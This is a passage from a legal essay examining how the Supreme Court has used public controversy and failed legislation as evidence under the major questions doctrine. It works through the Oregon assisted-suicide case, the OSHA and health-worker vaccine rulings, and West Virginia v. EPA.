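Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas and by Chief Justice Roberts, who would quote Kennedy's sentence with approval sixteen years later. Scalia thought the natural meaning of "legitimate medical purpose" excludes helping someone die. He cited medical authorities from Hippocrates to the American Medical Association, along with the 47 states that condemned the practice. Kennedy had conceded that this understanding of medicine was "at least reasonable".

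Scalia also attacked Kennedy's reading of "control". He argued that the word must have its ordinary meaning where the statute refers to controlling the "manufacture, distribution, and dispensing" of drugs, because nobody can add manufacturing to a schedule. He seems right. But Kennedy also argued that even if "control" has its ordinary meaning, the Act provides for controls against the diversion of drugs, and does not let the Attorney General decide what counts as diversion by deciding what counts as medicine.

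Scalia argued that the legitimacy of assisted suicide rests on "a naked value judgment" rather than on medical science, so the Secretary of Health has no special competence to decide it. That is a strong point against Kennedy's argument from expertise, but it doesn't explain why the Attorney General should make the value judgment instead. It might even seem to favor leaving the matter to elected legislators. Scalia answered that Congress had already enacted words that cover the practice. He wrote that demanding a clearer statement merely because a state had made the opposite choice would be a "novel and massive expansion" of the existing rules.

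Thomas also complained that the majority was inconsistent. Seven months earlier, the Court had held that the same Act overrode California's medical marijuana law. Thomas had dissented from that ruling out of concern for the states, and he found it perplexing that the majority now shared that concern.

Scalia did not directly answer the sentence about the debate, but he suggested that the decision was perhaps driven by a feeling that assisted suicide is "none of the Federal Government's business". If so, the majority was troubled by federal intrusion into a field that belongs to the states, and the public argument was incidental. This would also explain why the Court could so easily reuse the phrase. In both cases it let a state's own decision stand, allowing Washington to ban assisted suicide in 1997 and Oregon to permit it in 2006.

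### The argument from contestedness

Kennedy's sentence is too short to contain a full argument. To make the debate count against the Attorney General, though, one needs something like this:

1. Congress keeps deeply contested questions for itself.
2. Whether doctors may help patients to die is deeply contested.
3. So Congress did not hand that question to the Attorney General in vague words.

The second premise was obviously true in 1997, but the statute dates from 1970 and the public-interest provision from 1984, and no state had legalized assisted suicide by either date. If the first premise describes how legislators behave, the question must have been contested when they were legislating, and the debate Rehnquist observed in 1997 does not establish that. The earlier evidence arguably helps the government, because a legislator in 1970 who thought about assisted suicide at all would have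 known that the law almost everywhere was against it.

The first premise needs more scrutiny because the argument depends on it in every later case too. It is a claim about what Congress usually does, so in principle one can check it.

Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, surveyed 137 congressional staffers from both parties, both chambers and several committees to find out how legislation is written. The questions ranged from the rules of interpretation that drafters know and use to the deference that courts give agencies. Asking the people who draft statutes is better than the Court's method, which was largely guesswork, and is about the most direct way to test the first premise.

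But even a unanimous answer from staffers that Congress keeps politically significant questions for itself would not prove the premise. Staffers do not vote on bills, and those surveyed in the 2010s can't speak for the people who drafted the Controlled Substances Act. Political significance also differs from controversy, since nearly everyone can agree on the answer to a question that matters enormously. And drafters' intentions may not determine the text they produce. In a second article on the same survey, Bressman and Gluck report that staffers repeatedly said personnel, structure and process shape a statute's details more than the rules that courts apply. A vague phrase may be left over from several committees' work on a bill, in which case it doesn't reflect a decision to keep a question or delegate it.

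On the opposite view, legislators delegate contested questions because they are contested. Suppose a legislator's voters are evenly split over some practice. Voting either to ban it or to allow it will anger half of them, but voting for a statute that requires an agency to act in the "public interest" angers hardly anyone. When the agency decides, the legislator can blame it and even help the angry constituents complain.

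Judges who worry about delegation have described Congress doing something like this. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, Rehnquist thought Congress had left the labor secretary to decide whether to disregard possible future deaths because preventing them costs too much, one of the hardest questions an official could face. He considered this delegation unconstitutional. But his objection assumes that Congress had delegated the question, which Congress tends not to do, according to the first premise.

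Legislators who disagree may choose broad words to avoid blame, or because a majority will accept nothing more specific. In both cases, disagreement makes vague language more likely, and the vagueness is a sign that Congress left the question for others to decide.

The first premise and the blame theory are easier to reconcile than they look. Drafters may prefer to settle big questions and do so when they have the votes, but courts seldom need the major questions doctrine when Congress has settled a question clearly. The disputes that reach court are mostly over questions that Congress never thought of or could not agree on, and a general preference for settling questions is of little help with either. In Oregon's case, the most likely explanation is that nobody in 1970 was thinking about assisted suicide. If so, Kennedy's arguments from the structure of the Act still work, but the argument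 from contestedness fails, because Congress could not have reserved a question it had not thought of.

### Who decides what is major?

Chad Squitieri, a textualist critic of the doctrine, raises a more basic objection in *Who Determines Majorness* (2021). He asks whose judgment of political importance a court should apply, Congress's or its own, and argues that a textualist should accept neither.

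If the judgment belongs to Congress, the court must first choose which Congress. A textualist can easily rule out a later one. That leaves the Congress that passed the statute, but its members did not agree on which issues mattered most, and the text was whatever bargain they could strike. Squitieri restates the point in Law & Liberty's *Major Problems with Major Questions*, arguing that it is strange for textualists to defend the doctrine as a practical understanding of legislative intent when they have long held that 535 legislators share no single intent.

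Squitieri adds that the Congressional Review Act of 1996, the one statute in which Congress addressed major rules, rests on the opposite presumption from the doctrine. Under the Act, a "major rule" is, roughly, one that costs the economy at least $100 million a year or has other large economic effects. Such a rule takes effect after 60 days unless Congress passes a law to stop it, as it did in 2001 with a workplace rule on ergonomics. Squitieri infers that Congress expects agencies to decide major questions. This part of the case is weaker than the rest, because the Act can set a procedure for rules that agencies have the power to make without implying that a vague statute grants that power. Squitieri considers this objection and finds it hard to reconcile with the number of agencies the Act covers, but nearly every agency could issue some major rules under clear authority.

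Squitieri thinks that courts instead decide for themselves what is major. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), about tax credits for health insurance, the government office that applies the 1996 Act had classified the rule as "Non-Major". The Supreme Court still found a question of "deep 'economic and political significance'" and did not mention the classification, though Squitieri acknowledges that the parties had not raised it. Two years later Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, listed "congressional and public attention" among the signs of a major rule and conceded that the test had "a bit of a 'know it when you see it' quality".

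Squitieri illustrates the harm with a statute that lets an agency regulate "technological widgets". The agency regulates Widget X, and a court strikes down the rule because it considers Widget X a major question that Congress should have named. The doctrine makes a difference only when the statute's words are broad enough to cover Widget X, because otherwise the court could have ruled that it was not a technological widget. The legislators may have chosen broad words because they thought Widget X too minor to mention, and the court has now replaced their political judgment with its own. Squitieri compares this to a veto that Congress cannot override. The comparison goes a little too far, since Congress can pass a clearer statute, though it would have to find the votes again.

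The best reply is to give up the strict version of the doctrine for Barrett's milder view that importance is one clue to meaning among others. Taken at face value, the strict version requires at least unambiguous authority, as Wurman (2023) observes in *Importance and Interpretive Questions*. On Barrett's view, a court asks how a reasonable reader would have understood the statute when Congress passed it, as textualists do with everything else. The court need not discover how members of Congress ranked the issues, or rank the issues itself. Judging importance takes some discretion, but so does judging whether a price is reasonable or a burden is substantial, which courts do constantly.

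This reply answers much of Squitieri's objection, but it does not justify the strict rule. It also weakens the case for relying on controversy evidence, because a reader of the 1984 amendment would have seen at once that a power to criminalize any medical practice the Attorney General considers illegitimate is important, without knowing that the country would be arguing about assisted suicide thirteen years later.

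## The workplace vaccine rule: a divided public and the charge of partisanship

Justices appointed by Republican presidents voted on both sides of the Oregon case. Sixteen years later, in *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Court's six Republican appointees all voted to block a vaccine rule for large employers, and its three Democratic appointees voted to keep it. Public opinion on vaccine mandates had also split along party lines. The Oregon case had shown that a present-day debate is poor evidence of what an old statute means. The vaccine case gave critics a further complaint, that judges may notice a controversy most readily when their own party objects.

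### What OSHA ordered

OSHA published the rule on November 5, 2021. It required employers with at least 100 employees to make sure that people who worked indoors with others either got vaccinated or wore a mask and took a weekly test. Workers could claim medical and religious exemptions. OSHA estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The businesses and states that sued expected it to cost billions of dollars and to drive hundreds of thousands of people out of their jobs.

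The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the Secretary of Labor set "occupational safety and health standards", meaning standards reasonably necessary or appropriate for safe or healthful employment. OSHA normally has to propose a standard and consider public comments before adopting it. It can issue an emergency standard at once if employees face "grave danger" from harmful agents or "new hazards" and need the standard to protect them. OSHA relied on this emergency power for the workplace vaccine rule.

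The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, suspended the rule almost immediately. It called the question major partly because the rule "purports to definitively resolve one of today's most hotly debated political issues". Justice Kennedy had mentioned a debate in passing in the Oregon case to show that an issue was important, but the Fifth Circuit counted the debate itself against the agency.

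The Sixth Circuit then took over the combined lawsuits and voted two to one to let the rule go ahead. George W. Bush had appointed one of the two judges in the majority, so the lower courts did not divide perfectly by party. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court blocked the rule while the lawsuits continued, and OSHA withdrew it later that month.

### "Occupational"

The Supreme Court's unsigned opinion began with whether the question was major. The Court described the rule as a "significant encroachment into the lives—and health—of a vast number of employees" and asked whether the Act "plainly authorizes" it. Deacon and Litman point out that the Court had never before organized its whole reading of a statute around the major questions doctrine.

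The majority decided that the statute does not authorize the rule, mainly because of the word "occupational". People catch COVID at home, at school and at sporting events, so the majority classed it with crime and air pollution as a danger of daily life, which OSHA cannot regulate merely because people also face it at work. The majority accepted that OSHA could protect researchers who handle the virus, or people in unusually cramped workplaces, but this rule treated lifeguards and linemen the same as medics and meatpackers. The majority added that a worker cannot undo a vaccination at the end of the day, and that OSHA had never adopted a broad public health rule like this in its half century.

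In a joint dissent, Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan argued that the Act covers grave dangers employees face at work, even if they face the same dangers elsewhere. OSHA has long had rules about fire, faulty wiring and unsafe drinking water, all of which also threaten people at home. COVID spreads in shared indoor spaces, and employees have little control over who shares their workplace. The dissenters concluded that OSHA's officials were "acting well within the scope of their authority" and that the Court had replaced the officials' judgment with its own.

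On the text alone, the dissent seems to have the better argument. As Deacon and Litman observe, nothing in the Act confines OSHA to hazards that are unique to the workplace, and the majority had to demand plain authorization to read "OSHA may regulate dangers at work" as "OSHA may regulate only dangers peculiar to work". The majority's point that a vaccination can't be undone at the end of the workday is a good argument against compulsory vaccination, but this rule let employers offer masks and tests instead. The 1970 Act also says that nothing in it authorizes immunization of people who object on religious grounds, except where others' health or safety requires it. Congress probably would not have included that provision if it thought the Act had nothing to do with immunization.

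Wurman reads the majority more sympathetically. An "occupational" hazard could be one that people face at work or one that arises from the work they do, and the majority chose the second, narrower sense. If the word is ambiguous, the Court used importance to choose between two available meanings rather than override a clear one.

### The Senate votes to disapprove

On December 8, 2021, a majority of the Senate voted to disapprove of OSHA's rule. The House did not do the same, so the vote had no legal effect. The Supreme Court's majority called the vote the "most noteworthy action" that either chamber had taken concerning the rule.

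The majority was answering the dissenters, who had pointed out that in March 2021 Congress gave OSHA money to protect workers from COVID. Both sides were using events of 2021 to interpret a 1970 statute. The dissenters at least cited an enacted law, but the majority noted that Congress passed it six months before the government announced any vaccine rule.

Justice Gorsuch gave the Senate vote more weight in a concurrence that Justices Thomas and Alito joined. He built the opinion around the question "who decides?", which the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *The OSHA Mandate Decision and the Sixth Circuit* traces to Judge Jeffrey Sutton, who had written against the rule in the court below. Gorsuch answered that Congress and the states do. He noted that Congress had passed major laws about the pandemic without giving any agency the power to require vaccination, and that a majority of the Senate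 had "even voted to disapprove OSHA's regulation". He also argued that OSHA was not the agency one would associate with public health, and that its earlier rules had been modest and dealt with hazards like asbestos. He thought that if the Act did grant a power this large, it was probably unconstitutional.

The Senate's vote is much better evidence of opposition than the tobacco bills that O'Connor cited, because senators actually voted. But *INS v. Chadha* (1983) gives courts a reason not to give such a vote weight. An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, who was facing deportation, to stay. The House of Representatives then overruled the judge by resolution, under a statute that let a single chamber do so. The Supreme Court held this one-chamber veto unconstitutional, because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it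 to the President. Deacon and Litman use the case to argue against controversy evidence in general. It applies especially closely to the Senate's vote, because one chamber disapproved of what an agency had done and its disapproval then helped to defeat the agency in court.

Gorsuch could reply that he was treating the vote as evidence, not as law. The vote does show that the rule was controversial, which nobody doubted, but it is very weak evidence of what authority Congress granted in 1970.

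### The other vaccine rule

The Court decided *Biden v. Missouri*, about a vaccine rule for workers in hospitals and other medical facilities, on the same day. The rule came from the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the federal programs that pay for the care of older and poorer Americans. Somin (2022), in *A Major Question of Power*, calls both mandates sweeping, but the Court let this one take effect. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined the three Democratic appointees in the majority.

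| | Workplace rule | Health worker rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who was covered | About 84 million employees of large employers | More than 10 million workers at facilities that take federal money |
| What they had to do | Get vaccinated, or wear a mask and test weekly | Get vaccinated |
| Key words in the statute | "Occupational safety and health standards" | Requirements "necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients |
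| Did the majority ask whether the question was major? | Yes | No |
| Result | Blocked, 6–3 | Allowed, 5–4 |

The health worker rule was also controversial. According to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report Biden v. Missouri 21A240*, a summary for state attorneys general, Louisiana and Missouri each led a group of states in suing over it, and district courts had blocked it. It was also stricter for individual workers than the workplace rule, since it offered no testing alternative. If controversy makes a question major, the Court should have asked for plain authorization here too. Instead it said that the rule "fits neatly within the language of the statute", the kind of language courts use in ordinary cases.

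The statute behind the rule for health workers was not obviously clearer than OSHA's. Justice Thomas, dissenting, noted that its words about health and safety come at the end of a list of administrative requirements, such as keeping clinical records and providing nurses around the clock, and argued that they cover only similar things. *Fractured court blocks vaccine-or-test requirement* (Howe, 2022) reports his view that Congress would have chosen to "specifically authorize" a vaccine mandate if it had wanted one. Five months earlier, the Court had used a similar list to narrow the statute behind the eviction moratorium. The law professor Mila Sohoni, whom Deacon and Litman quote, thinks that a purely textualist Court would have decided both vaccine cases the other way, upholding the OSHA rule and striking down the one for health workers.

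The better explanation is how closely each rule matched its agency's job. A hospital that infects its patients is failing to provide the care Medicare pays for, and health workers already had to be vaccinated against diseases such as hepatitis B and measles. A rule for every large employer has no comparable link to what most of those employers do. The distinction is sensible, but it concerns how the rule relates to the statute, and a court could draw it without knowing anything about public opinion.

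The Court did consider support for the vaccine rule when it upheld the requirement for health care facilities. The American Medical Association's *Vaccine requirement upheld, but only in health care facilities* reports that the Court referred to briefs filed by the association and more than a dozen other medical organizations. The Court wrote that health workers and public health organizations overwhelmingly supported the rule, and it took their support as a sign that Congress had authorized this kind of regulation. In the OSHA case, the Court pointed to disagreement in the Senate, and it didn't explain in either opinion why it looked to the medical profession in one case and the Senate in the other.

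Deacon and Litman suggest how the Court might have distinguished the cases if it had tried. It might have found less controversy about requiring vaccination for health workers, or described the subject as the safety of federally funded hospitals, which has a long regulatory history, rather than vaccination, which has a short one. They worry that a court can make almost any rule look major or routine by choosing how to describe it.

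### Narrowing a law without repealing it

Deacon and Litman's main complaint is that a political argument can in effect amend a statute. This follows from the doctrine's two steps. A court that finds a policy controversial is more likely to call it major, and if it does, it requires the statute to grant that particular power clearly, so language that would otherwise have covered the policy is no longer enough.

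The controversy may not have existed when Congress passed the law. Deacon and Litman argue that in the vaccine case it came partly from a sustained campaign. President Trump compared the virus to the flu, commentators claimed that vaccines made infection more likely, and several Republican-controlled states banned vaccine mandates. By the end of 2021, a place's vaccination rate closely tracked how its people voted. The great political significance that the Court then found in the OSHA rule was partly a result of that campaign.

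So opponents can narrow a law without the votes to repeal it. Deacon and Litman compare this with *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), in which the Court struck down a law that let the President cancel individual spending items after signing them. The Court objected that the President was amending statutes on his own. Deacon and Litman think a policy's opponents now have a similar power, even when they are a minority. Their related argument about the Senate filibuster concerns failed bills.

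People had plenty of reasons to oppose vaccination other than winning a lawsuit about the 1970 Act. The problem is that their opposition counts as evidence that the question is major, whatever their motives. This effect works only against the rule, since supporters can seldom end a controversy by supporting the rule more strongly.

Older measures of importance are less open to the charge of partisanship. In a 1980 case about benzene, a plurality of the Court cited OSHA's estimates that its standard would require about $266 million in capital investment and $34 million a year thereafter. In a 2014 case about greenhouse gases, the Court noted that the EPA's reading would raise the annual cost of administering permits from $12 million to more than $1.5 billion. Companies can exaggerate such figures, but political opposition does not make a rule more expensive. Deacon and Litman do not recommend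 cost as a test, and it would miss an inexpensive rule that takes away something people value, but it does measure an effect of the rule itself.

The damage from controversy evidence depends on how often it changes a result. Deacon and Litman concede that no single sign of majorness appears to be enough, and a federal appeals court said much the same in 2023. The OSHA rule was so broad and so new that the Court would almost certainly have called it major even if the public had been indifferent. In cases like that, the evidence is redundant and harmless. It would matter in a closer case, where a court would have upheld the rule if it had been less controversial. There the objection is hard to answer, because the text, the cost and the agency's expertise would be the same whether or not people were upset about the rule.

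### Do judges notice their own party's objections?

Deacon and Litman also argue that judges tend to find a policy controversial when the party that appointed them opposes it. They do not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. A judge's sense of what is extraordinary comes from the judge's own worldview, and presidents choose judges partly for their views.

The charge of partisanship rests partly on polls. More than half of Democrats supported the eviction moratorium, against 16 percent of Republicans. A majority of Americans supported a vaccine mandate, but only 35 percent of Republicans supported one for large companies. In both cases the Republican appointees on the Court sided with the Republican public. At oral argument, Justice Alito dwelt on the risks of vaccination, which was also a theme of the political opposition.

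These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A policy that divides the parties sharply is controversial by any definition, so a perfectly neutral judge would have noticed these controversies too. To show bias, one needs policies that were just as controversial but that Democrats opposed, and one needs to find the same Justices failing to notice. Deacon and Litman offer three:

- *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020) upheld the Trump administration's power to exempt employers with religious or moral objections from having to cover contraception.
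- *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) upheld President Trump's ban on entry by people from several mostly Muslim countries, which had set off protests at airports across the country.
- *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) held that Congress's authorization of force after the September 11 attacks let the President detain an American citizen, though it did not mention detention.

In each case the Court accepted broad wording and did not ask for anything more specific.

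The contraception case is a poor example of party loyalty, because Justices Breyer and Kagan agreed that the agency had the power to create exemptions. *Hamdi* is also a poor example, because Breyer joined the main opinion and Justice Scalia dissented. Both cases came before 2021, when the Court began to require clear authorization in the way it does now, although *Hamdi* came after the tobacco ruling.

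The entry ban case is harder to defend against the charge of partisanship, since the Court divided 5–4 along party lines. Defenders can distinguish it in two ways. First, the President has some constitutional authority of his own over foreign affairs and national security, so he may need less authorization from Congress there. Deacon and Litman answer that the Court decided both *Hamdi* and the entry ban case by interpreting statutes, not on that ground. Second, and more persuasively, the immigration statute lets the President "suspend the entry" of any class of foreigners whose entry he finds harmful, which is what he did. The Court might have found that authorization clear even if it had thought the question major, though it would have been reassuring to see it consider whether the question was major.

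Between August 2021 and June 2023, the Court ruled in five cases on the eviction moratorium, the two vaccine rules, the power plant rule and student debt cancellation. Democratic appointees cast all 15 of their votes for the government's power. Republican appointees cast 28 of their 30 votes against it, with Roberts and Kavanaugh casting the other two in the health worker case.

The division doesn't show which side was being partisan, or whether either was. Democratic administrations had adopted all five policies. A Justice who disliked Democratic policies would have voted against them, as would one who distrusted broad claims of regulatory power by any administration. Only a ruling on a comparable Republican policy could distinguish these explanations, and the Court did not issue one under the new doctrine until the tariff case of 2026.

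### Consent and gridlock

Gorsuch's concurrence in *West Virginia* gives the best reason for treating controversy as more than a rough sign of importance. He argued that a law usually needs broad agreement because a bill has to pass two chambers and go to the President, and that laws therefore reflect a range of views and tend to last. But an agency's rule may have "the support only of the party currently in power".

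Suppose the country is split 55 to 45 over some practice. The majority will usually have to win over part of the minority or make concessions to it to pass a law, but it only has to hold the presidency to issue a rule, which the next administration can undo just as easily. The difference between the two procedures grows as the public becomes more evenly divided. On this argument, controversy helps a court identify the cases in which it matters most that Congress decides rather than an agency. The OSHA rule fits well because the agency had used its emergency power and skipped the usual public comment.

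But the 1970 Act had already been through the demanding legislative procedure, and Congress agreed then that OSHA should be able to respond quickly to new hazards. If that agreement covers vaccination, the rule has the consent that Gorsuch is looking for, and otherwise it is unlawful, regardless of how many people support it now. Gorsuch's argument explains why courts should take care in deciding whether the agreement covers vaccination, but they can't learn the answer from a poll or a Senate vote in 2021.

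Critics of the doctrine often add that Congress is now too divided to supply the clear laws that courts demand. The Federalist Society's *A Critique of the ‘Congressional Dysfunction’ Critique of the Major Questions Doctrine* replies to Deacon and Litman. It argues that the Constitution made lawmaking difficult on purpose, and that a permanent constitutional principle should not depend on whether Congress is working well this decade. Congress also still passes important laws, including major statutes in 2021 and 2022 on pandemic relief, infrastructure, computer chips, climate and same-sex marriage.

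This is a fair answer to the view that gridlock entitles agencies to fill the gap, because agencies do not gain power when Congress fails to act. However, the examples are less helpful than the essay suggests. It calls these laws bipartisan, but the pandemic relief and climate laws passed with no Republican votes, through a budget procedure that mostly cannot be used to give agencies new regulatory powers.

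The reply also does not answer the complaint about controversy, and may strengthen it. If the Constitution makes it hard to change the law, it should be as hard to take a power away from OSHA as to give it one. Someone who values the difficulty of legislation has reason to object when public controversy is enough to remove a power that would otherwise take an act of Congress to remove.

### Importance as ordinary evidence

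Wurman defends a more modest doctrine, close to Barrett's, that doesn't depend on a theory of consent. He argues that people usually speak clearly when they give others authority over important matters. When a statute is ambiguous, the importance of the power an agency claims is therefore evidence that Congress did not grant it.

Wurman relies partly on Gluck and Bressman's survey of congressional staffers. Only 28 percent said that drafters intend agencies to fill gaps or resolve ambiguities on major policy questions, and 33 percent said so of questions of major political significance, while 99 percent said so of implementation details. Levin objects that almost a third is a lot of people, and that the survey did not define "major". Wurman answers that only that third would support the opposite presumption, that Congress does leave such questions to agencies.

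He also draws on legal scholar Ryan Doerfler's work on how people use the word "know". Calling a statute clear amounts to claiming to know what it means, and people want more evidence before they claim to know something when more depends on it. That is why jurors need greater certainty to convict a defendant than to award damages. A reader who readily accepts that OSHA can require hard hats may reasonably want more evidence that the same words let the agency regulate the health of millions. Wurman acknowledges that experiments give this mixed support. In one set, higher stakes did not make people with a fixed amount of evidence more reluctant to say that someone knew something, but people who could ask for more evidence did so when the stakes were higher.

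High stakes could also favor the agency. If the question is whether OSHA has broken the law, a judge should be very sure before blocking a rule that might save thousands of lives. Wurman replies that agencies have only the powers that statutes give them, so they must show their authority. That settles who has to persuade the court, but wrongly blocking the rule would still do just as much harm.

Wurman says the stakes in the OSHA case were higher because the rule applied to millions of people, had effects that lasted beyond the workday, and was "hugely controversial". The first two factors describe what the rule did, and a reader in 1970 would have recognized them just as easily. Controversy matters only as a sign of something else, such as how much people valued the choice that the rule restricted. Wurman responds to the charge that judges cannot say what is major by arguing that they are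 allowed to know what everyone knows. He is right about what is important today, but this does not show that a controversy from 2021 would have affected how anyone understood "occupational" in 1970.

Wurman's account applies to ambiguous words but not to merely broad ones, because Congress often delegates important questions in broad language and people have come to expect it. He also concedes that a court that starts by declaring a question major may find ambiguity too easily. His reasoning supports the majority in the OSHA case if "occupational" has two distinct meanings. If the word instead has one broad meaning that covers whatever endangers people at work, his version of the doctrine would have let the rule stand.

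## The Clean Power Plan: what it means for Congress to have rejected a bill

When the Court blocked the vaccine rule, it could cite a vote in which most senators had opposed the rule. Less than six months later, in *West Virginia v. EPA* (June 2022), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress had "considered and rejected" a climate program multiple times, although neither chamber had voted down any of the bills he cited. The case also contains the Justices' fullest argument about what a failed bill can prove.

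### What the EPA tried to do

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act dates from 1970 and covers pollution from industrial sites such as power plants. The EPA first has to identify the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking account of cost, energy needs and other effects. It then calculates how much plants would emit using that system and sets its limit at that level. Section 111(d) applies to existing plants and covers only pollutants that the Act's two larger programs leave out. The states write the rules to meet the EPA's limit.

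Before 2015 the EPA had used section 111(d) for only four pollutants from five kinds of source. Each time, the best system it chose was a way for a site to run more cleanly. For landfills, it was a flare that burned off the gases.

Carbon dioxide is harder to control in this way. Coal plants were already close to their best possible efficiency, so the EPA concluded that improving them would cut emissions only slightly. Its Clean Power Plan of October 2015 therefore combined three measures as the best system. Coal plants would burn coal more efficiently, gas plants would take over some of their output, and wind and solar power would take over some of the output of both. The EPA called the second and third measures "generation shifting", and most of the reductions would come from them.

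The owner of a coal plant could comply by running it less, by building or investing in cleaner generation, or by buying credits from companies that had cut their emissions. Buying and selling credits under an overall limit is called cap-and-trade. The EPA set the limits so low that no existing coal plant could have met them with better equipment alone. It projected that coal's share of the country's electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030.

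The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, the Trump administration repealed it in 2019, and a federal appeals court then threw out the repeal. By that time power companies had beaten the plan's national target, mainly by shifting generation for commercial reasons. The Biden administration said it would write a new rule instead of reviving the old one. The Court decided the case anyway, and held 6–3 that Congress had not given the EPA the power to adopt the plan.

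### Where Roberts used the failed bills

Roberts called the question major for several reasons. The EPA had never used section 111 to move production from one kind of plant to another, and 111(d) was an obscure provision that it had seldom used. The agency expected the plan to cost billions of dollars and close dozens of coal plants. Roberts also thought that Congress would want to decide for itself how much coal power the country should have.

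Chief Justice Roberts mentioned failed legislation in two places. When he summarized why the question was major, he wrote that the EPA's reading let it adopt a program that Congress had "conspicuously and repeatedly declined to enact itself". Seven pages later, he wrote that Congress had "consistently rejected" cap-and-trade proposals, citing a House bill and a Senate bill from 2009, and that it had declined to enact a carbon tax, citing bills from 2011 and 2013.

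In the next sentence, taken from the Oregon case, Roberts wrote that the importance of the issue and the "earnest and profound debate across the country" about the EPA's basic scheme made the claimed delegation "all the more suspect". The four bills are the only evidence of a debate in that passage, which cites no polls or state laws to show that the country was debating generation shifting.

Once Roberts had found the question major, he required clear authorization and did not find it in the word "system", which he called "an empty vessel". His best argument at this stage came from enacted law. In 1990 Congress put section 111 into its present form without mentioning emissions trading there, although it expressly authorized trading in two other parts of the Act in the same legislation.

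Justice Kagan, dissenting, replied that one of those 1990 provisions describes a trading program as a "system", so Congress evidently thought the word could cover one. She also argued that "system" is broad rather than vague, and that Congress chose it so that the EPA could respond to problems nobody had foreseen. When Congress amended section 111 in 1977, it required a "technological" system for new plants but left that word out for existing ones. This last point is hard to answer, and Roberts avoided it by declining to decide whether "system" covers only measures taken at individual plants. His concern about how far the power would go was stronger, because an agency that may shift generation can choose to shift a little or a lot. Kagan thought the statute's references to cost and energy needs limited the power enough.

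### Gorsuch's triggers

Roberts did not set out a general test for majorness. Justice Gorsuch came closer in a concurrence that Justice Alito joined, where he gathered from earlier cases a list of situations in which the doctrine applies:

1. An agency claims the power to resolve a matter of great political significance, or to end an "earnest and profound debate".
2. It seeks to regulate a significant part of the economy, or to make private parties spend billions of dollars.
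3. It intrudes on an area that belongs to state law.

He added that the list might not be complete, and that the Clean Power Plan met every item on it.

Kennedy had cited the debate over assisted suicide to show that the issue was important. In the first trigger, Gorsuch objected instead to an agency's *ending* a debate. That is closer to Rehnquist's concern in 1997, when he declined to cut off the assisted suicide debate by judicial ruling. But a regulation ends a debate much less firmly than a constitutional ruling does, because the next administration can repeal it, as happened to the Clean Power Plan within four years.

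Gorsuch treated failed bills as part of the same trigger. He wrote that the Court has found it "telling" when Congress has considered and rejected bills authorizing something like the agency's action, because the agency may be trying to get around the legislative process. As an example, he quoted President Obama's warning that if Congress would not act soon, "I will".

### Kagan quotes Gorsuch against himself

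Kagan thought the majority should ignore the failed climate bills, just as she should ignore the failure of bills to block the Clean Power Plan. In her view, the choice that counts is the one Congress made when it wrote section 111. She also had a precedent about the same statute in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where the Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and wrote that later Congresses' failure to limit those gases "tells us nothing about what Congress meant" in the Act.

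She also quoted Gorsuch's own majority opinion in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a Supreme Court case about employers who had fired workers for being gay or transgender. Gorsuch held that the firings violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination because of sex. The employers had objected that Congress had considered several proposals to add sexual orientation to the Act and had enacted none of them. They argued that the Court should take this history into account.

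Gorsuch asked what Congress's failure to amend the Act could show. Some legislators might have thought the Act already covered gay workers and needed no change. Others might have seen that it did and hoped nobody else would notice, and still others might have been too busy with other things to consider the matter. He concluded that speculation about why a later Congress declined to legislate is a "particularly dangerous" basis for interpreting a law that an earlier Congress passed. His explanations overlap with Scalia's list of what congressional silence may mean.

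In *West Virginia*, Gorsuch answered Kagan in a footnote. He wrote that the Court had not used failed legislation "to resolve what a duly enacted statutory text means", but only to decide the earlier question of whether the agency's action was major. On this account, he was consistent with *Bostock*, which concerned only the meaning of a text. No agency was claiming a power in that case, so the Court did not have to decide whether a question was major.

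Whether the footnote succeeds depends partly on what the failed bills were and why they failed.

### What happened to each bill

In *Looking for Your Friends at a Cocktail Party*, the law professor Greg Dotson traced the bills Roberts cited and some he did not. The title comes from a joke Scalia liked to repeat, that using legislative history is like looking over the guests at a crowded party for your friends.

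| Measure | What it would have done | What happened | Cited by Roberts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Clean Energy and Security Act (2009) | Cap-and-trade for the whole economy | Passed the House; never became law | Yes |
| Clean Energy Jobs and American Power Act (2009) | The Senate's companion bill | No floor vote | Yes |
| Save Our Climate Act (2011) | Carbon tax | Did not advance in committee; no vote in either chamber | Yes |
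| Climate Protection Act (2013) | Carbon tax | Did not advance in committee; no vote in either chamber | Yes |
| House bill of 2011 | More analysis before the EPA could finish its section 111 rules | Never became law | No |
| House bill of 2012 | No power plant rule until the EPA made findings about carbon capture | Never became law | No |
| House bill of 2014 | No such rule unless the EPA could meet certain conditions | Passed the House; never became law | No |

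Strictly speaking, Congress did not reject any of the four measures that Roberts cited. Only one reached a vote of a full chamber, and it passed. Dotson doubts that Congress even "considered" the carbon taxes, since no committee advanced them.

The 2009 House bill is the most important of the four, but its failure is hard to interpret because a senator could have opposed it and still welcomed a narrower rule for power plants. The bill ran to more than 1,400 pages and fell within the jurisdiction of more than eight committees. It contained tax breaks for poorer families, efficiency rules for buildings and help with financing nuclear reactors. Its cap-and-trade program would have covered the entire economy, raised hundreds of billions of dollars by auctioning permits, and cut national emissions by more than 80 percent. Some opponents objected to how it would affect the oil industry, which the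 Clean Power Plan did not regulate.

Congress also faced a different question in these bills from the one before the Court. The failed tobacco bills would have given the FDA jurisdiction over tobacco, so they at least concerned the agency's power. Under the 2009 bill, Congress itself would have adopted a national program. A legislator who votes against adopting a policy has not said whether an agency may adopt a smaller version of it under an existing law. The carbon tax proposals are even less relevant, since nobody thought the EPA was claiming a power to tax.

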